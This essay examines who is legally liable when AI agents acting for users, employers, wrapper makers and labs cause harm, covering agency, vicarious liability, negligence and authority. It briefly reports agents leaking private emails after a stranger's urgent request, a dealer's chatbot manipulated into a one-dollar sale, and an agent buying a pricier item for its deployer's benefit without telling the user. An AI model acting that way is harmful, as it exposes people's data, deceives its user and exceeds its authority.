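# Who answers for AI agents that act for loosely affiliated principals

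## The people behind an AI agent and the ways the law can reach them

Liability law for AI agents determines who must pay or face punishment when an agent acting on someone's behalf does harm. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code. It usually acts for several people and firms at once. A user gives it a task, a business deploys it, one company built the application, and another trained the model. Quite possibly, none of them ordered the harmful act.

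Courts were deciding when one party must answer for another's actions long before computers existed. Employers answer for their workers, and candidates sometimes answer for campaign workers, companies for independent sellers, and military commanders for troops. The rules depend on who hired whom, who could give orders, and what outsiders had reason to believe. They are hardest to apply to a loosely affiliated principal, meaning a person or organisation that benefits from an agent's work or lends it a name, data or tools, without employing it or directing it closely.

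### The chain behind one act

There is no consensus on what an AI agent is, according to a Singaporean government framework of January 2026 quoted by Raji and Bashir (2026) in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. The framework instead describes common features of agents, which plan somewhat independently and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares a language model to a copilot that produces content on request, and an AI agent to an autopilot. The human specifies less when using an agent. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, imagine a traveller who asks for a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and for a dentist's appointment to be moved if the times clash. The traveller leaves the software to choose the airline, the fare and the wording of the note to the dentist.

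Suppose the traveller's employer supplies this assistant to its staff, and the traveller asks it to buy the ticket. The assistant is a wrapper, a third party's application built around a model. It adds its own instructions to the traveller's request and sends both to the servers that run the model. The company running those servers, the host, may add instructions and filters too. The model then returns text, part of which is a call to a tool, here an airline's booking system. The wrapper's code carries out the call and sends the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the job is done. The AI agent may also start sub-agents, such as one to compare fares and another to write to the dentist. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes such hand-offs to humans as well as to other AI agents.

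| Link in the chain | What it controls | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's weights (the learned numbers that shape its behaviour) and its safety training | Its own training and test results | The tools and permissions that a particular wrapper adds |
| Host | Filters, system-level instructions, access to the model | Requests and replies passing through its servers | What happens in the world after a reply |
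| Wrapper maker | The application's instructions, tools, memory and logs | How the application behaves, if it keeps logs | Why the model answered as it did |
| Operator (here the employer) | The task, and the accounts and data it hands over | Results, bills, complaints | Instructions inside the wrapper, and flaws known further up |
| User | The request | The conversation and the outcome | Weights, hidden instructions and filters |
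| Tool provider | The data and functions its service returns | The calls it receives | The goal behind a call |
| Sub-agent | Its piece of the task | The instructions passed to it | The original request, unless someone passes it on |

One company can fill several of these roles, as when a lab trains a model, hosts it and sells its own assistant. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) adds data providers, compute providers and brokers to the list.

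The actors in this chain who know about a risk are often not the ones who can control it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users best understand how they will use the AI and how a failure would affect them, but they may not know about weaknesses that someone identified earlier in the chain, and no single actor has all the relevant information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model is combined with particular tools, although some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to address in the model than in every application built on it.

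Outsiders can steer an AI agent too. The model reads its owner's instructions and a stranger's email through the same process and has no reliable way to verify who wrote each. Cheong and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing private data, including Social Security numbers and medical records, after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent.

If the ticket is for the wrong day, two papers differ on who should answer for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and would assign a failure to whoever controls the layer that failed. A document naming the employer as owner would not make the employer responsible for layers it doesn't control. Under *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whoever connects the model to tools answers for accepting its reply and acting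 on it, and the owner of the AI agent bears the ultimate responsibility. If the model misread a date, the first approach would hold the lab responsible, and the second would hold the wrapper maker and the employer responsible.

Both are proposals. The layered one matches blame to power, which seems fairer, but the injured person must then show which layer failed, and that is often impossible from the outside. Cheong and colleagues point out that without logs or the developer's instructions, the same bad output could reflect inadequate testing, a knowingly accepted risk or a deliberate trade-off to prevent something worse. The downstream rule doesn't require the victim to find the failed layer, but it holds people liable for faults they could neither see nor repair.

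### What the law means by an agent

In law, "agent" describes a relationship. The standard US definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts widely follow although it does not bind them. Agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The agent also gains the power to affect the principal's legal relations with others (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). For example, a broker with the right authority can commit a client to a sale.

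A volunteer can be an agent. Under *Agent and Principal*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the agreement may be implied or oral, the agent may work unpaid, and the right to control how the work is done counts as much as actual control.

The standard agency relationship has two parties, such as a homeowner and the broker who sells the house. The law treats larger arrangements among humans as sets of two-party relationships. Under the Restatement, two or more people may jointly appoint one agent as coprincipals. An agent with authority to do so may also appoint a subagent, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Each of these arrangements still begins when a principal or an agent appoints someone.

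AI deployment, by contrast, involves many parties, a structure Cheong and colleagues call polyadic. The traveller has no contract with most of the companies in the chain. Control, which is central to the legal definition, is spread across weights, hidden instructions, tools and filters that the user can neither observe nor change. A seller can try to bribe or charm a human broker but cannot reshape how the broker thinks, whereas a model developer shapes from the start how the AI agent will weigh its options. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

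The user's role also depends on the set-up. An earlier version of the Cheong paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, treats someone who tells an airline's AI agent to book a seat under $300 as at best a third party dealing with the airline. A novice author whose literary agency uses an AI agent to pitch manuscripts may be a principal, but the agency is the legal agent and the software is its means of doing the work.

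Many parties do steer an AI agent, but these examples suggest that this is less of an obstacle to liability than it looks. A victim needs only to find a person or company whose own conduct, or relationship to a wrongdoer, satisfies some rule of liability, and need not identify a single true principal. This holds whether or not courts decide that software can itself be an agent in law.

### Direct, vicarious and strict liability

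Direct liability is liability for one's own fault. If a café owner hires a delivery driver without asking whether he can drive, and the driver hits a cyclist, the owner is liable for her own carelessness in choosing him. Most such claims are in negligence, which requires a duty to take care, a failure to meet the required standard, and foreseeable harm as a result. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* summarises how a panel of English lawyers, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, expects negligence to apply to AI. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model would mostly not be liable where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

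Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong because of one's relationship to that person. If the café owner has checked the driver's licence and record, and the driver then runs a red light on a delivery, she pays even though she did nothing wrong, because he was her employee and was doing the job she gave him. The driver is also liable. In the Taskforce's view of English law, vicarious liability requires a human or corporate wrongdoer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the Taskforce's conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, which is not a legal person, but that an employer can be vicariously liable for a worker's negligent misuse of one.

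Strict liability can apply even when no one was careless. If a wiring defect in a new toaster burns down a kitchen, the manufacturer pays, however diligent its engineers were. The victim must prove the defect and the harm. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but pure software does not count as "goods" under the Act, so the Act does not cover AI delivered over the internet, as Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026) notes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does cover defective software.

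Of the three, only vicarious liability depends on affiliation. A person can be liable for carelessness that harms a stranger, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective toaster without any tie to the person who used it. When an organisation was only peripherally involved, the dispute is often entirely about how close its affiliation was.

### How close is the affiliation?

Four questions help to classify an organisation. They are not a legal test, and the answers do not add up to a score.

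| Question | Close | Loose | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the agent? | The organisation picked it and set its task | The organisation picked the people and left the tools to them | The organisation had no part in the choice |
| Who can stop it? | The organisation can halt it at once | The organisation can only withdraw something it relies on, such as data | The organisation can only ask |
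| Who profits? | The work serves the organisation's purposes | The organisation shares the benefit with others | Any benefit is accidental |
| Whose name does it use? | The organisation's, with permission | The organisation's, without permission or protest | Somebody else's |

Choice is relevant to assent, which an agency relationship requires. The power to stop an AI agent is relevant to control, but it is weaker evidence than choice, since a landlord can evict a shop without ever having run it. For vicarious liability, the American Law Institute requires a stronger form of control, the right to control the manner and means of the work.

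Profit matters because a worker leaves the scope of employment by taking an independent course of conduct that isn't intended to serve any purpose of the employer. But profit alone is weak evidence of responsibility, since a café gains from the busker outside its door without being liable for what he does.

An agent's apparent authority can bind a principal. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Someone who knows that outsiders wrongly believe an agent may act for that person, and that they may act on this belief, can also be liable to them for failing to take reasonable steps to correct it.

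### An invented case: the wrong polling date

In an invented case, a national party gives its volunteers a list of voters to contact. One volunteer loads the list into a texting assistant and enters the party's name as the sender. A start-up sells the assistant, which is built on a large lab's model. The assistant creates sub-agents to divide the work, and one of them tells 40,000 voters the wrong polling date. The party never approved the tool, and nobody involved wanted voters to get the wrong date.

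Most parts of this scenario are real. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group that wanted to elect Chris Taylor sent AI messages to 1.1 million people before the state's 2026 Supreme Court election. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes Convos, a company that sells campaigns a chatbot to promote their candidate and sends the mass texts that start the conversations. The error is also plausible. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays NPR's report of a study of seven chatbots, in which 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into turning up on the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The study tested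 chatbots that answer questions, so it gives no error rate for campaign texts.

In the invented case, the volunteer is both operator and user, the start-up is the wrapper maker, and the lab is the model developer. The voters are third parties. The volunteer can end the mailing, the start-up can switch off the assistant, and the lab can cut off access to the model. The start-up may have a log of every text, but the party may learn of the mistake only when voters start calling.

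The party's affiliation is hard to place because the four answers conflict. The party supplied the list, but the volunteer chose the tool. Once the party knows about the mailing, it can tell the volunteer to stop, but it cannot turn the software off itself. The mailing was meant to help the party, though this message may have cost it votes. The volunteer put the party's name on all 40,000 texts, and the party had trusted the volunteer with its voter list but never authorised the use of this software.

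## Employers' liability for workers, and whether software can count as one

The most common form of vicarious liability is an employer's liability for its workers, which US lawyers call *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the superior answer". AI agents now do some of the work that employees used to do, but neither English nor US law currently treats them as employees for this purpose, because the rule passes a worker's liability on to the employer and software cannot itself be liable. Most of the reasons for the rule still apply to software, though, and employers owe other duties that cover some of the cases the rule misses.

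### The two-stage test

English judges decide these claims in two stages, which Lord Burrows summarised in the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). At the first stage, the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer must be employment or something akin to it. If there is no employment contract, the judge compares the relationship with one. The judge considers whether the defendant pays for the work in money or in kind, how far it controls the work, how integral the work is to what it does, who benefits, how the role begins and ends, and whether the role fits into a hierarchy.

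At stage two, the wrongful conduct must be so closely connected with what the employer authorised that a court can fairly and properly regard it as done in the course of the job. A delivery driver's running a red light on his round easily meets this test. Punching a neighbour on his day off does not, even if he moved to that street only because of the job. It is never enough that the wrong would not have happened without the employment.

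An older version of the rule, from a 1907 textbook by Sir John Salmond, covered acts the employer had authorised, and unauthorised ways of doing those acts. It suited careless driving but not deliberate crimes, since nobody would describe sexually abusing a child as a way of looking after the child. Many of the cases that stretched the rule were about abuse.

### How courts moved the limits

The Children's Foundation, a Canadian charity, ran two homes for emotionally troubled children. Its staff did everything a parent would do, including bathing the children and putting them to bed. The charity checked on one man before hiring him and was told he was suitable, but he was a paedophile and abused children in his care. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held the charity vicariously liable although it had not known of the danger. The court asked whether the employer's enterprise,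 and the power it gave the worker, had materially increased the risk of the wrong. A job that involves being alone with children while bathing them materially increases the risk of abuse. Providing a staff lounge doesn't materially increase the risk that a worker will attack his wife's lover there, even if the lover is a colleague.

England's close-connection test, adopted in 2001, drew on this Canadian decision. English judges then loosened stage one as well. In 2012 they held a Catholic institute liable for abuse by its teaching brothers, who had taken vows and had no employment contract with it. In 2016 they held the prison service liable after a prisoner working in the kitchen carelessly dropped a bag of rice on a woman's back.

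The Supreme Court tightened both stages on the same day in 2020. In one case, Barclays Bank had sent job applicants, many of them teenagers, to a doctor who examined them in his house, and they alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank booked the appointments and supplied the report form, but it paid him by the report, with no retainer, and its work was a small part of his practice. The claim failed at stage one because he was in business for himself. In the other case, the supermarket chain Morrison had asked an internal auditor to send payroll data to its external auditors. He did so, but he also put a copy online because he held a grudge over disciplinary proceedings. Although he was an employee and had the data only because of his job, the claim failed at stage two because he was pursuing a vendetta against the company rather than doing its business.

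The claim in *BXB* passed the first stage but failed the second. An elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation raped a friend, also a member, in a back room of his own home. His role was unpaid but akin to employment, because the organisation assigned him work integral to its aims, could appoint and remove him, and had a hierarchy into which his role fitted. But he was not acting as an elder when he raped her. The woman's lawyer argued that he never took off his "metaphorical uniform" among members of the congregation. Lord Burrows thought this unrealistic, reasoning that nobody would seriously hold the organisation liable if the elder had injured her through bad driving while taking her family to the airport for a holiday.

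Australian law limits vicarious liability to employment. In 1971 a Catholic assistant priest twice abused a five-year-old boy while visiting the boy's family. The Diocese had appointed the priest, provided his accommodation and could remove him, and two lower courts held it vicariously liable. A majority of the High Court of Australia reversed them in *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024) because the priest was not an employee. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 326* (2024), the majority thought that extending liability beyond employment would produce uncertainty and was a job for legislatures.

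*Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) objects that two relationships identical in substance can lead to opposite results, depending on whether a contract exists. The objection seems right, at least for a priest whose bishop had as much control over him as an employer would. The state of Victoria has since reversed the decision for child abuse claims, including old ones (Parliament of Victoria, *Law change for victim-survivors of institutional child abuse*, 2026).

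### Independent contractors and the US test of control

Someone who hires an independent contractor is not vicariously liable for the contractor's wrongs, because the contractor runs a separate business and decides how to do the work. Oxford Law Blogs points out that the doctor in the Barclays case could refuse an examination, which showed how little control the bank had, and that he bore the risks of his own practice. In England, the label in the contract doesn't settle whether someone is an independent contractor. Lady Hale, who gave the leading judgment in the Barclays case, accepted that people who are technically self-employed may still be part and parcel of someone else's business.

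To decide whether a worker is an employee, US courts focus on the hirer's right to control the manner and means of the work, as the Restatement requires. A foreman who tells a worker which tiles to lift controls the manner, while a homeowner who tells a roofer to fix a leak by Friday controls only the result. Judges also look at who supplies the tools and the workplace, whether the worker is paid by time or by the job, how much skill the work needs, and whether it is part of the hirer's regular business. An unpaid worker can count as an employee.

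An AI agent doesn't fit well as either an employee or an independent contractor. An operator that approves every step has more control over the agent than a foreman has over a worker. An operator that sets only a goal and a budget looks more like a homeowner who hires a contractor. Yet the software has no business of its own and can't turn down work to serve a better customer. The start-up that sells the software may be an independent contractor to its customer, but that doesn't settle the status of the software itself.

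### Do the reasons for the rule apply to software?

In *Bazley*, the Canadian judges gave compensation and deterrence as the two main reasons for vicarious liability. English judges rely mostly on a third reason, enterprise risk, and the UK Supreme Court noted that deterrence has played no part in English case law.

The simplest argument for employers' liability is compensation. A worker often can't pay damages, and the employer usually can. Software owns nothing, so the people it harms need a solvent defendant even more. But this argument would also justify holding any rich bystander liable. In *BXB*, the religious organisation had more money than the rapist, and Lord Burrows held that this could not justify extending liability beyond its principled limits.

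The deterrence argument needs more adjustment to fit software. Employers can prevent accidents by organising and supervising work well. The Supreme Court of Canada expected liability to push them beyond the minimum care that negligence law demands, and to encourage them to discipline bad workers. An operator can't discipline an AI agent by docking its pay, but it can test the software before use, narrow its permissions, require human approval for risky steps, or buy a better product. These measures may well work better than warning an employee, because a single change can apply to every copy the operator runs. The division of control described earlier weakens this deterrence. A travel company can't retrain the lab's model, so liability for a hidden flaw in it can only encourage the company to buy elsewhere.

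Under the enterprise-risk argument, an organisation that benefits from the work of someone integrated into it should also bear the cost of wrongs done in that work. This argument applies most naturally to software. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) observes that AI decision-making, like human decision-making, is imperfect, so wider use inevitably causes some harm. A company that replaces ten clerks with an AI agent still benefits from their work and still exposes customers to mistakes, so it would be odd if the replacement reduced its liability.

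A clerk normally has one employer, but thousands of firms may use the same model and pay the same lab, so it is hard to decide whose enterprise created the risk. English law can hold more than one defendant vicariously liable for the same wrong. In the case of the teaching brothers, the religious institute and the bodies that managed the school were both vicariously liable for the same abuse. That precedent would help a victim only if software could commit a wrong.

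### Why software has no liability to pass on

The argument against applying the rule directly is short:

1. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another person committed.
2. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company that can hold rights and duties, can commit a legal wrong.
3. An AI agent is not a legal person.
4. An AI agent therefore commits no legal wrong, and its operator has no liability to take over.

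The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The third premise holds unless a legislature changes the law. The second holds because the law defines a wrong as the breach of a duty, and software owes no duties to anyone. A driver who carelessly hits a cyclist, for example, is liable because he breached a duty he owed the cyclist.

The first premise is more open to dispute. The High Court of Australia separated two things that lawyers often call vicarious liability. When a human agent signs a contract with authority, the law attributes the agent's *act* to the principal, who is bound as if she had signed it herself. In true vicarious liability, the law attributes only the worker's *liability* to the employer. Lord Burrows took a similar view in England, reasoning that the worker owes the duty and commits the wrong, and the employer is liable for it.

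Some scholars have doubted that the two need different rules. Neyers (2024), in *HCA on Vicarious Liability of bishop for priests*, recalls that Cecil Wright argued in the 1930s that no principle required the difference. If courts attributed acts in both situations, the legal status of whoever performed the act would matter less. A judge could treat the operator as having sent the AI agent's message and then ask whether sending it breached the operator's own duty. But the highest courts in England and Australia have chosen the other theory. Even if the act were attributed to the operator, a negligence claim would fail if a reasonable person in the operator's position would have trusted the software.

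The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English lawyers, accepts the argument in its final statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted. The Taskforce defines AI as autonomous technology. Its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the results, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). These features do not make AI a legal person. The statement does not bind judges, but they have adopted earlier Taskforce statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

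The US Restatement reached a similar position in 2006. Under one of its comments, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and is, at present, an instrumentality of the person who uses it. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty tool. This position rules out *respondeat superior* for software and also prevents a company from escaping responsibility by describing its software as a separate person.

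### Proposals to treat software like a worker

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares AI with products, animals and slaves, but argues that the relationship between principal and agent is the best analogy, though an imperfect one. She would therefore make the people behind an AI system strictly liable for the accidents it causes.

This goes further than the rule it copies, which makes an employer liable without fault, but usually only if the worker did something wrong. If the café's driver was driving perfectly and a cyclist swerved into him, neither the driver nor the café owner has to pay. Dropping this requirement for AI would give people harmed by AI a better claim than people harmed by human workers. Perhaps they should have one, since they may be unable to find out why the software failed, but that is an argument for a new rule, which the employment analogy can't justify.

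Mihailis Diamantis, a US law professor, would keep the requirement that the worker be an employee but let some algorithms qualify. Under his proposal, which Brady discusses in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a corporation would employ an algorithm if it substantially controlled the algorithm and substantially benefited from it. The corporation would then answer for harm the algorithm caused as though a human employee had caused it. This closes a loophole, since a company could otherwise reduce its liability by automating a job.

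It also raises the question of who the employer is. A lab controls a model's weights and earns money from its use, while the business using it controls the task and keeps the results, so both could qualify. Stage two would also need adapting. The auditor in Morrison was outside his job because he acted on a personal grudge, but an AI agent has no private life to which a court could attribute its conduct. The nearest equivalent may be an AI agent that follows a stranger's email against its operator's interests, although a court might equally see that as a normal risk of using such software.

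A court that treats the act as if a human had done it needs a standard of conduct. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, and would hold the people and companies that use the technology responsible. A court would then not need to determine what the software intended. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay would keep intent but infer it from what a system does, as courts already attribute intent to companies.

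Comparing an AI agent to a human worker is easiest when the agent does a familiar job. A judge can find it careless for software to send a customer's medical file to a stranger if it would be careless for a human clerk to do so. The comparison is harder when software has fewer accidents overall but makes mistakes that no competent person would make. Judging each act by human standards would make the operator pay for those mistakes without giving it credit for the accidents avoided.

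### What remains if the rule does not apply

Employers remain vicariously liable for workers who misuse AI. If an accountant copies an AI agent's figures into a client's tax return without checking them, the firm answers for the accountant's carelessness, whatever the software's legal status. This rule covers much of today's use, but less of it as workers stop reviewing what the software does.

Under the Restatement, a principal is also directly liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Ordinary negligence law imposes similar duties on people who use dangerous or unreliable tools. The Society for Computers and Law reports that the Taskforce's examples of negligence by professionals include choosing an unsuitable AI tool, skipping due diligence, testing inadequately and failing to verify outputs. A professional can also be liable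 for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

The supervision required of an organisation depends on what it could foresee. The boy in *Bird* also sued the Diocese for supervising the priest carelessly. He lost that claim because the trial judge did not accept that the Diocese knew or ought to have known of the risk by 1971. The charity in *Bazley* had checked its worker before hiring him. When a wrongdoer has a clean record, vicarious liability may be the victim's only claim against the organisation, and that claim is not available when software causes the harm.

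The Taskforce thinks negligence will often be enough. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). How close this comes to strict liability depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the "kind" of act. An operator can easily foresee that an AI agent will make some mistake with money, but may not foresee that it will take out a loan in a customer's name. Where nobody was at fault and no product liability rule applies, the victim bears the loss.

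Causation can be hard to prove even where several parties were careless. A victim must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach. According to Mishcon de Reya, the final statement adds that English courts could relax this requirement where several breaches each contributed to a single harm and none was necessary or sufficient on its own. It may then be enough that the defendant's breach materially contributed to the harm. The exception could help someone harmed by a poorly tested model inside a badly designed application, though she must still show that each defendant she sues was careless.

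Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that whoever owes them remains responsible even after hiring someone else to do the work. A hospital, for example, must ensure that its patients receive careful treatment. If a surgeon is careless, the hospital has breached its own duty, even if it chose her well and she is an independent contractor. Schools owe a non-delegable duty to pupils, and employers owe their staff a safe system of work. These duties arise where the defendant has taken on a particular responsibility for someone's safety, often by taking that person into its care.

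Such a duty is the closest existing substitute for vicarious liability for software. In a point added to its final statement, the Taskforce concluded that a party owing such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the party had to prevent, even if the party was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. A hospital that lets an AI agent set drug doses could be liable for a fatal dose even if it had tested the agent carefully. Since software can't be careless, a court would presumably ask whether the patient received the care that the hospital had to ensure.

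Australian law has expanded in this direction since *Bird*. In February 2026 the High Court held a Catholic diocese liable for a priest's assault on a child in 1969. K&L Gates' *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) reports that a non-delegable duty can now cover deliberate wrongs, even if the wrongdoer is not an employee. The harm must have been reasonably foreseeable, and the institution must have assumed responsibility for the child's safety. Gomes and Mohseni had already argued in *Vicarious Liability and the Triumph of Form in Bird* (2025) that non-delegable duties rest on insecure foundations and should not extend to intentional wrongs. The duty usually doesn't protect a stranger who receives an AI agent's message, because it depends on a relationship like that between a hospital and its patient.

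### The polling-date case

In the invented case, a volunteer used an unapproved texting assistant, and one of its sub-agents told 40,000 voters the wrong polling date. A voter who sues must first identify a legal wrong, which is already difficult because negligence law compensates people much more readily for a broken leg than for a lost vote. Suppose the local law does recognise the claim.

The sub-agent committed no wrong, so the voter needs a human or corporate wrongdoer. The most likely one is the volunteer, who sent thousands of messages without checking the date. For the party to be vicariously liable in England, the volunteer's role must be akin to employment. *BXB* shows that an unpaid role can qualify. A volunteer who works regular shifts under a local organiser, follows a script and can be dismissed is fairly similar to the elder in that case, while one who downloads a list and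 texts from home whenever it suits is much less so. In Australia the vicarious liability claim would fail without an employment relationship. A US court would ask whether the party had the right to control how the volunteer contacted voters.

Stage two is easier for the voter. The party gave out the list so that volunteers would contact the people on it, and using unapproved software was an unauthorised way of doing an authorised job. Salmond's 1907 test would have covered that. If the volunteer had sent the wrong date to sabotage the party, the case would look more like Morrison's.

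Now suppose the volunteer was careful. The assistant had a good record, and the volunteer checked a sample of the texts and found every date correct. The sub-agent later changed the date without warning. The volunteer did nothing wrong, so there is no liability of the volunteer's for the party to take over. If a careless paid canvasser had sent the same 40,000 texts, the party might have had to pay.

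The party could still be liable for its own carelessness. It gave volunteers a voter list, and the voter could argue that the party should have set rules about which software they could use with the list. By 2026 campaigns were sending AI messages to voters, so the party would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Ignoring the first calls from confused voters would be a separate failure of supervision. A non-delegable duty is a weaker basis for liability, since the party never took the voters into its care. The start-up is at greater risk of liability than the lab because it sold a product for this use and could have tested whether the dates stayed correct when sub-agents divided the work.

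## What the principal allowed, seemed to allow or later accepted

An organisation can answer for what someone does in its name without employing that person. For example, a homeowner must go through with the sale her broker agreed, even though the broker runs his own business. The broker's authority binds her to the sale. She may have given him that authority in advance, led the buyer to believe he had it, or approved the deal afterwards. Political parties, charities and brands often rely on people they don't employ, so authority is frequently the only link between them and a harmful act.

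Most disputes about authority concern contracts, but the same rules cover wrongs. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm done by an agent acting with actual authority if the agent committed a wrong, or if the principal would have committed one by doing the same thing. If a car dealer knows that a car's brakes are failing and lets an unsuspecting salesman tell a buyer that they are fine, the dealer is liable. The dealer's liability doesn't depend on the salesman's, so the rule helps when the agent is software, which has no liability of its own to pass on.

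### Actual authority

An agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal said or did that the principal wants it done. Express authority comes from the principal's words. Implied authority covers whatever else the agent can reasonably infer the principal wants.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant whose boss tells her at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone. Delivery services cost $75, $100 or $150, and she picks the most expensive. She probably has implied authority to do so, because the matter is urgent and her boss set no limit. In Riedl and Desai's earlier version of the example, the boss caps the cost at $100, and an assistant who spends $150 has to cover the extra $50 herself.

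Whoever relies on an agent's authority normally has to prove it. That is hard for outsiders, who rarely see the instructions.

An AI agent may leave better evidence of what its principal allowed than a phone call between a boss and an assistant. The law firm FKKS suggests that a user's commands, settings and permission toggles could show express authority, and that a habit of letting the software do a kind of task could show implied authority. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a wrapper adds to each request, is usually evidence of what the wrapper's maker wanted, since the user may never have seen it.

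Credentials are weaker evidence of authority than they look. An AI agent with the password to a bank account can empty it, but sharing the password doesn't by itself authorise that, just as giving a plumber a house key doesn't authorise him to sell the furniture. A logged approval of one payment is much stronger evidence than a blanket permission that the user clicked through during installation.

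### Apparent authority

Apparent authority depends on what outsiders could see. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, a 1964 English case, a property company let one of its directors act as managing director although it had never appointed him to the post. He hired architects, and the company had to pay them because its own conduct had given them reason to believe he could hire them.

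To establish apparent authority, the outsider has to prove that the principal gave them reason to believe the agent had authority. An agent can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to have authority. When apparent authority exists, the principal can be liable for wrongs the agent commits by using it, such as lying to a customer.

A company that puts a chatbot on its website is a clear case of a principal creating an appearance of authority. Suppose a shop's system prompt forbids discounts above 10%, and the chatbot offers a customer 20%. The hidden limit doesn't help the shop much, since the customer had no way to know about it. But the customer must reasonably believe the shop authorized the offer. In 2023 a user manipulated a California car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and nobody could reasonably have thought the dealer meant it.

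Appearances also matter when a consumer's AI agent buys something. A seller who receives an order from a customer's own account, paid for with her stored card, has good reason to think she wanted it. FKKS considers the law on this unsettled, including whether a customer has agreed to terms of use that only her software has processed.

### Ratification

A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. Suppose a clerk orders 500 chairs without permission. The owner learns of it and puts the chairs in the conference hall. She now has to pay for them as if she had ordered them.

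The supplier would have to prove that she knew the important facts when she accepted the chairs. Under the Restatement she must also accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep the chairs and reject the price. English law, unlike the Restatement, also requires the agent to have presented himself as acting for someone else. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), an agent bought wheat in his own name for more than his principals had allowed. They approved the purchase the next day, then refused the wheat. The House of Lords held that they didn't have to pay, because the seller never knew he was dealing with anyone except the agent.

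When the agent is an AI, the difficult part of proving ratification is showing that the principal knew what the agent did. A firm that reads an invoice for a subscription its software bought without permission, and keeps using the subscription, has probably ratified the purchase. But if the software records 10,000 actions a day in a log that nobody opens, the firm doesn't know about most of them. Even so, a US court can find that a principal took the risk if it accepted the result knowing that it lacked the facts. Chains of contractors make knowledge even harder to prove.

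| Basis | What the claimant must show | Likely evidence with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The principal wanted the act, expressly or by implication | Commands, system prompts, permission settings, spending limits, past approvals |
| Apparent authority | The claimant reasonably believed in the authority because of the principal's own conduct | The website, brand or account through which the software acted |
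| Ratification | The principal knew the important facts and accepted the act | Payment, continued use, alerts that somebody read |

### Applying the rules to software

Strictly, none of this fits an AI agent, because software can't consent to act for anyone and the test for actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. Desai and Riedl therefore advise against applying agency law directly. They use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and they worry that describing software as an independent agent would help companies disown it. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, disagrees, arguing that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way.

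In everyday cases, the same company is liable whether its software is treated as a tool or as an agent. If a shop's chatbot is a tool, the shop made the offer itself; if the chatbot is an agent, it made the offer with the shop's apparent authority. US legislatures have largely avoided choosing between these views for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed its actions.

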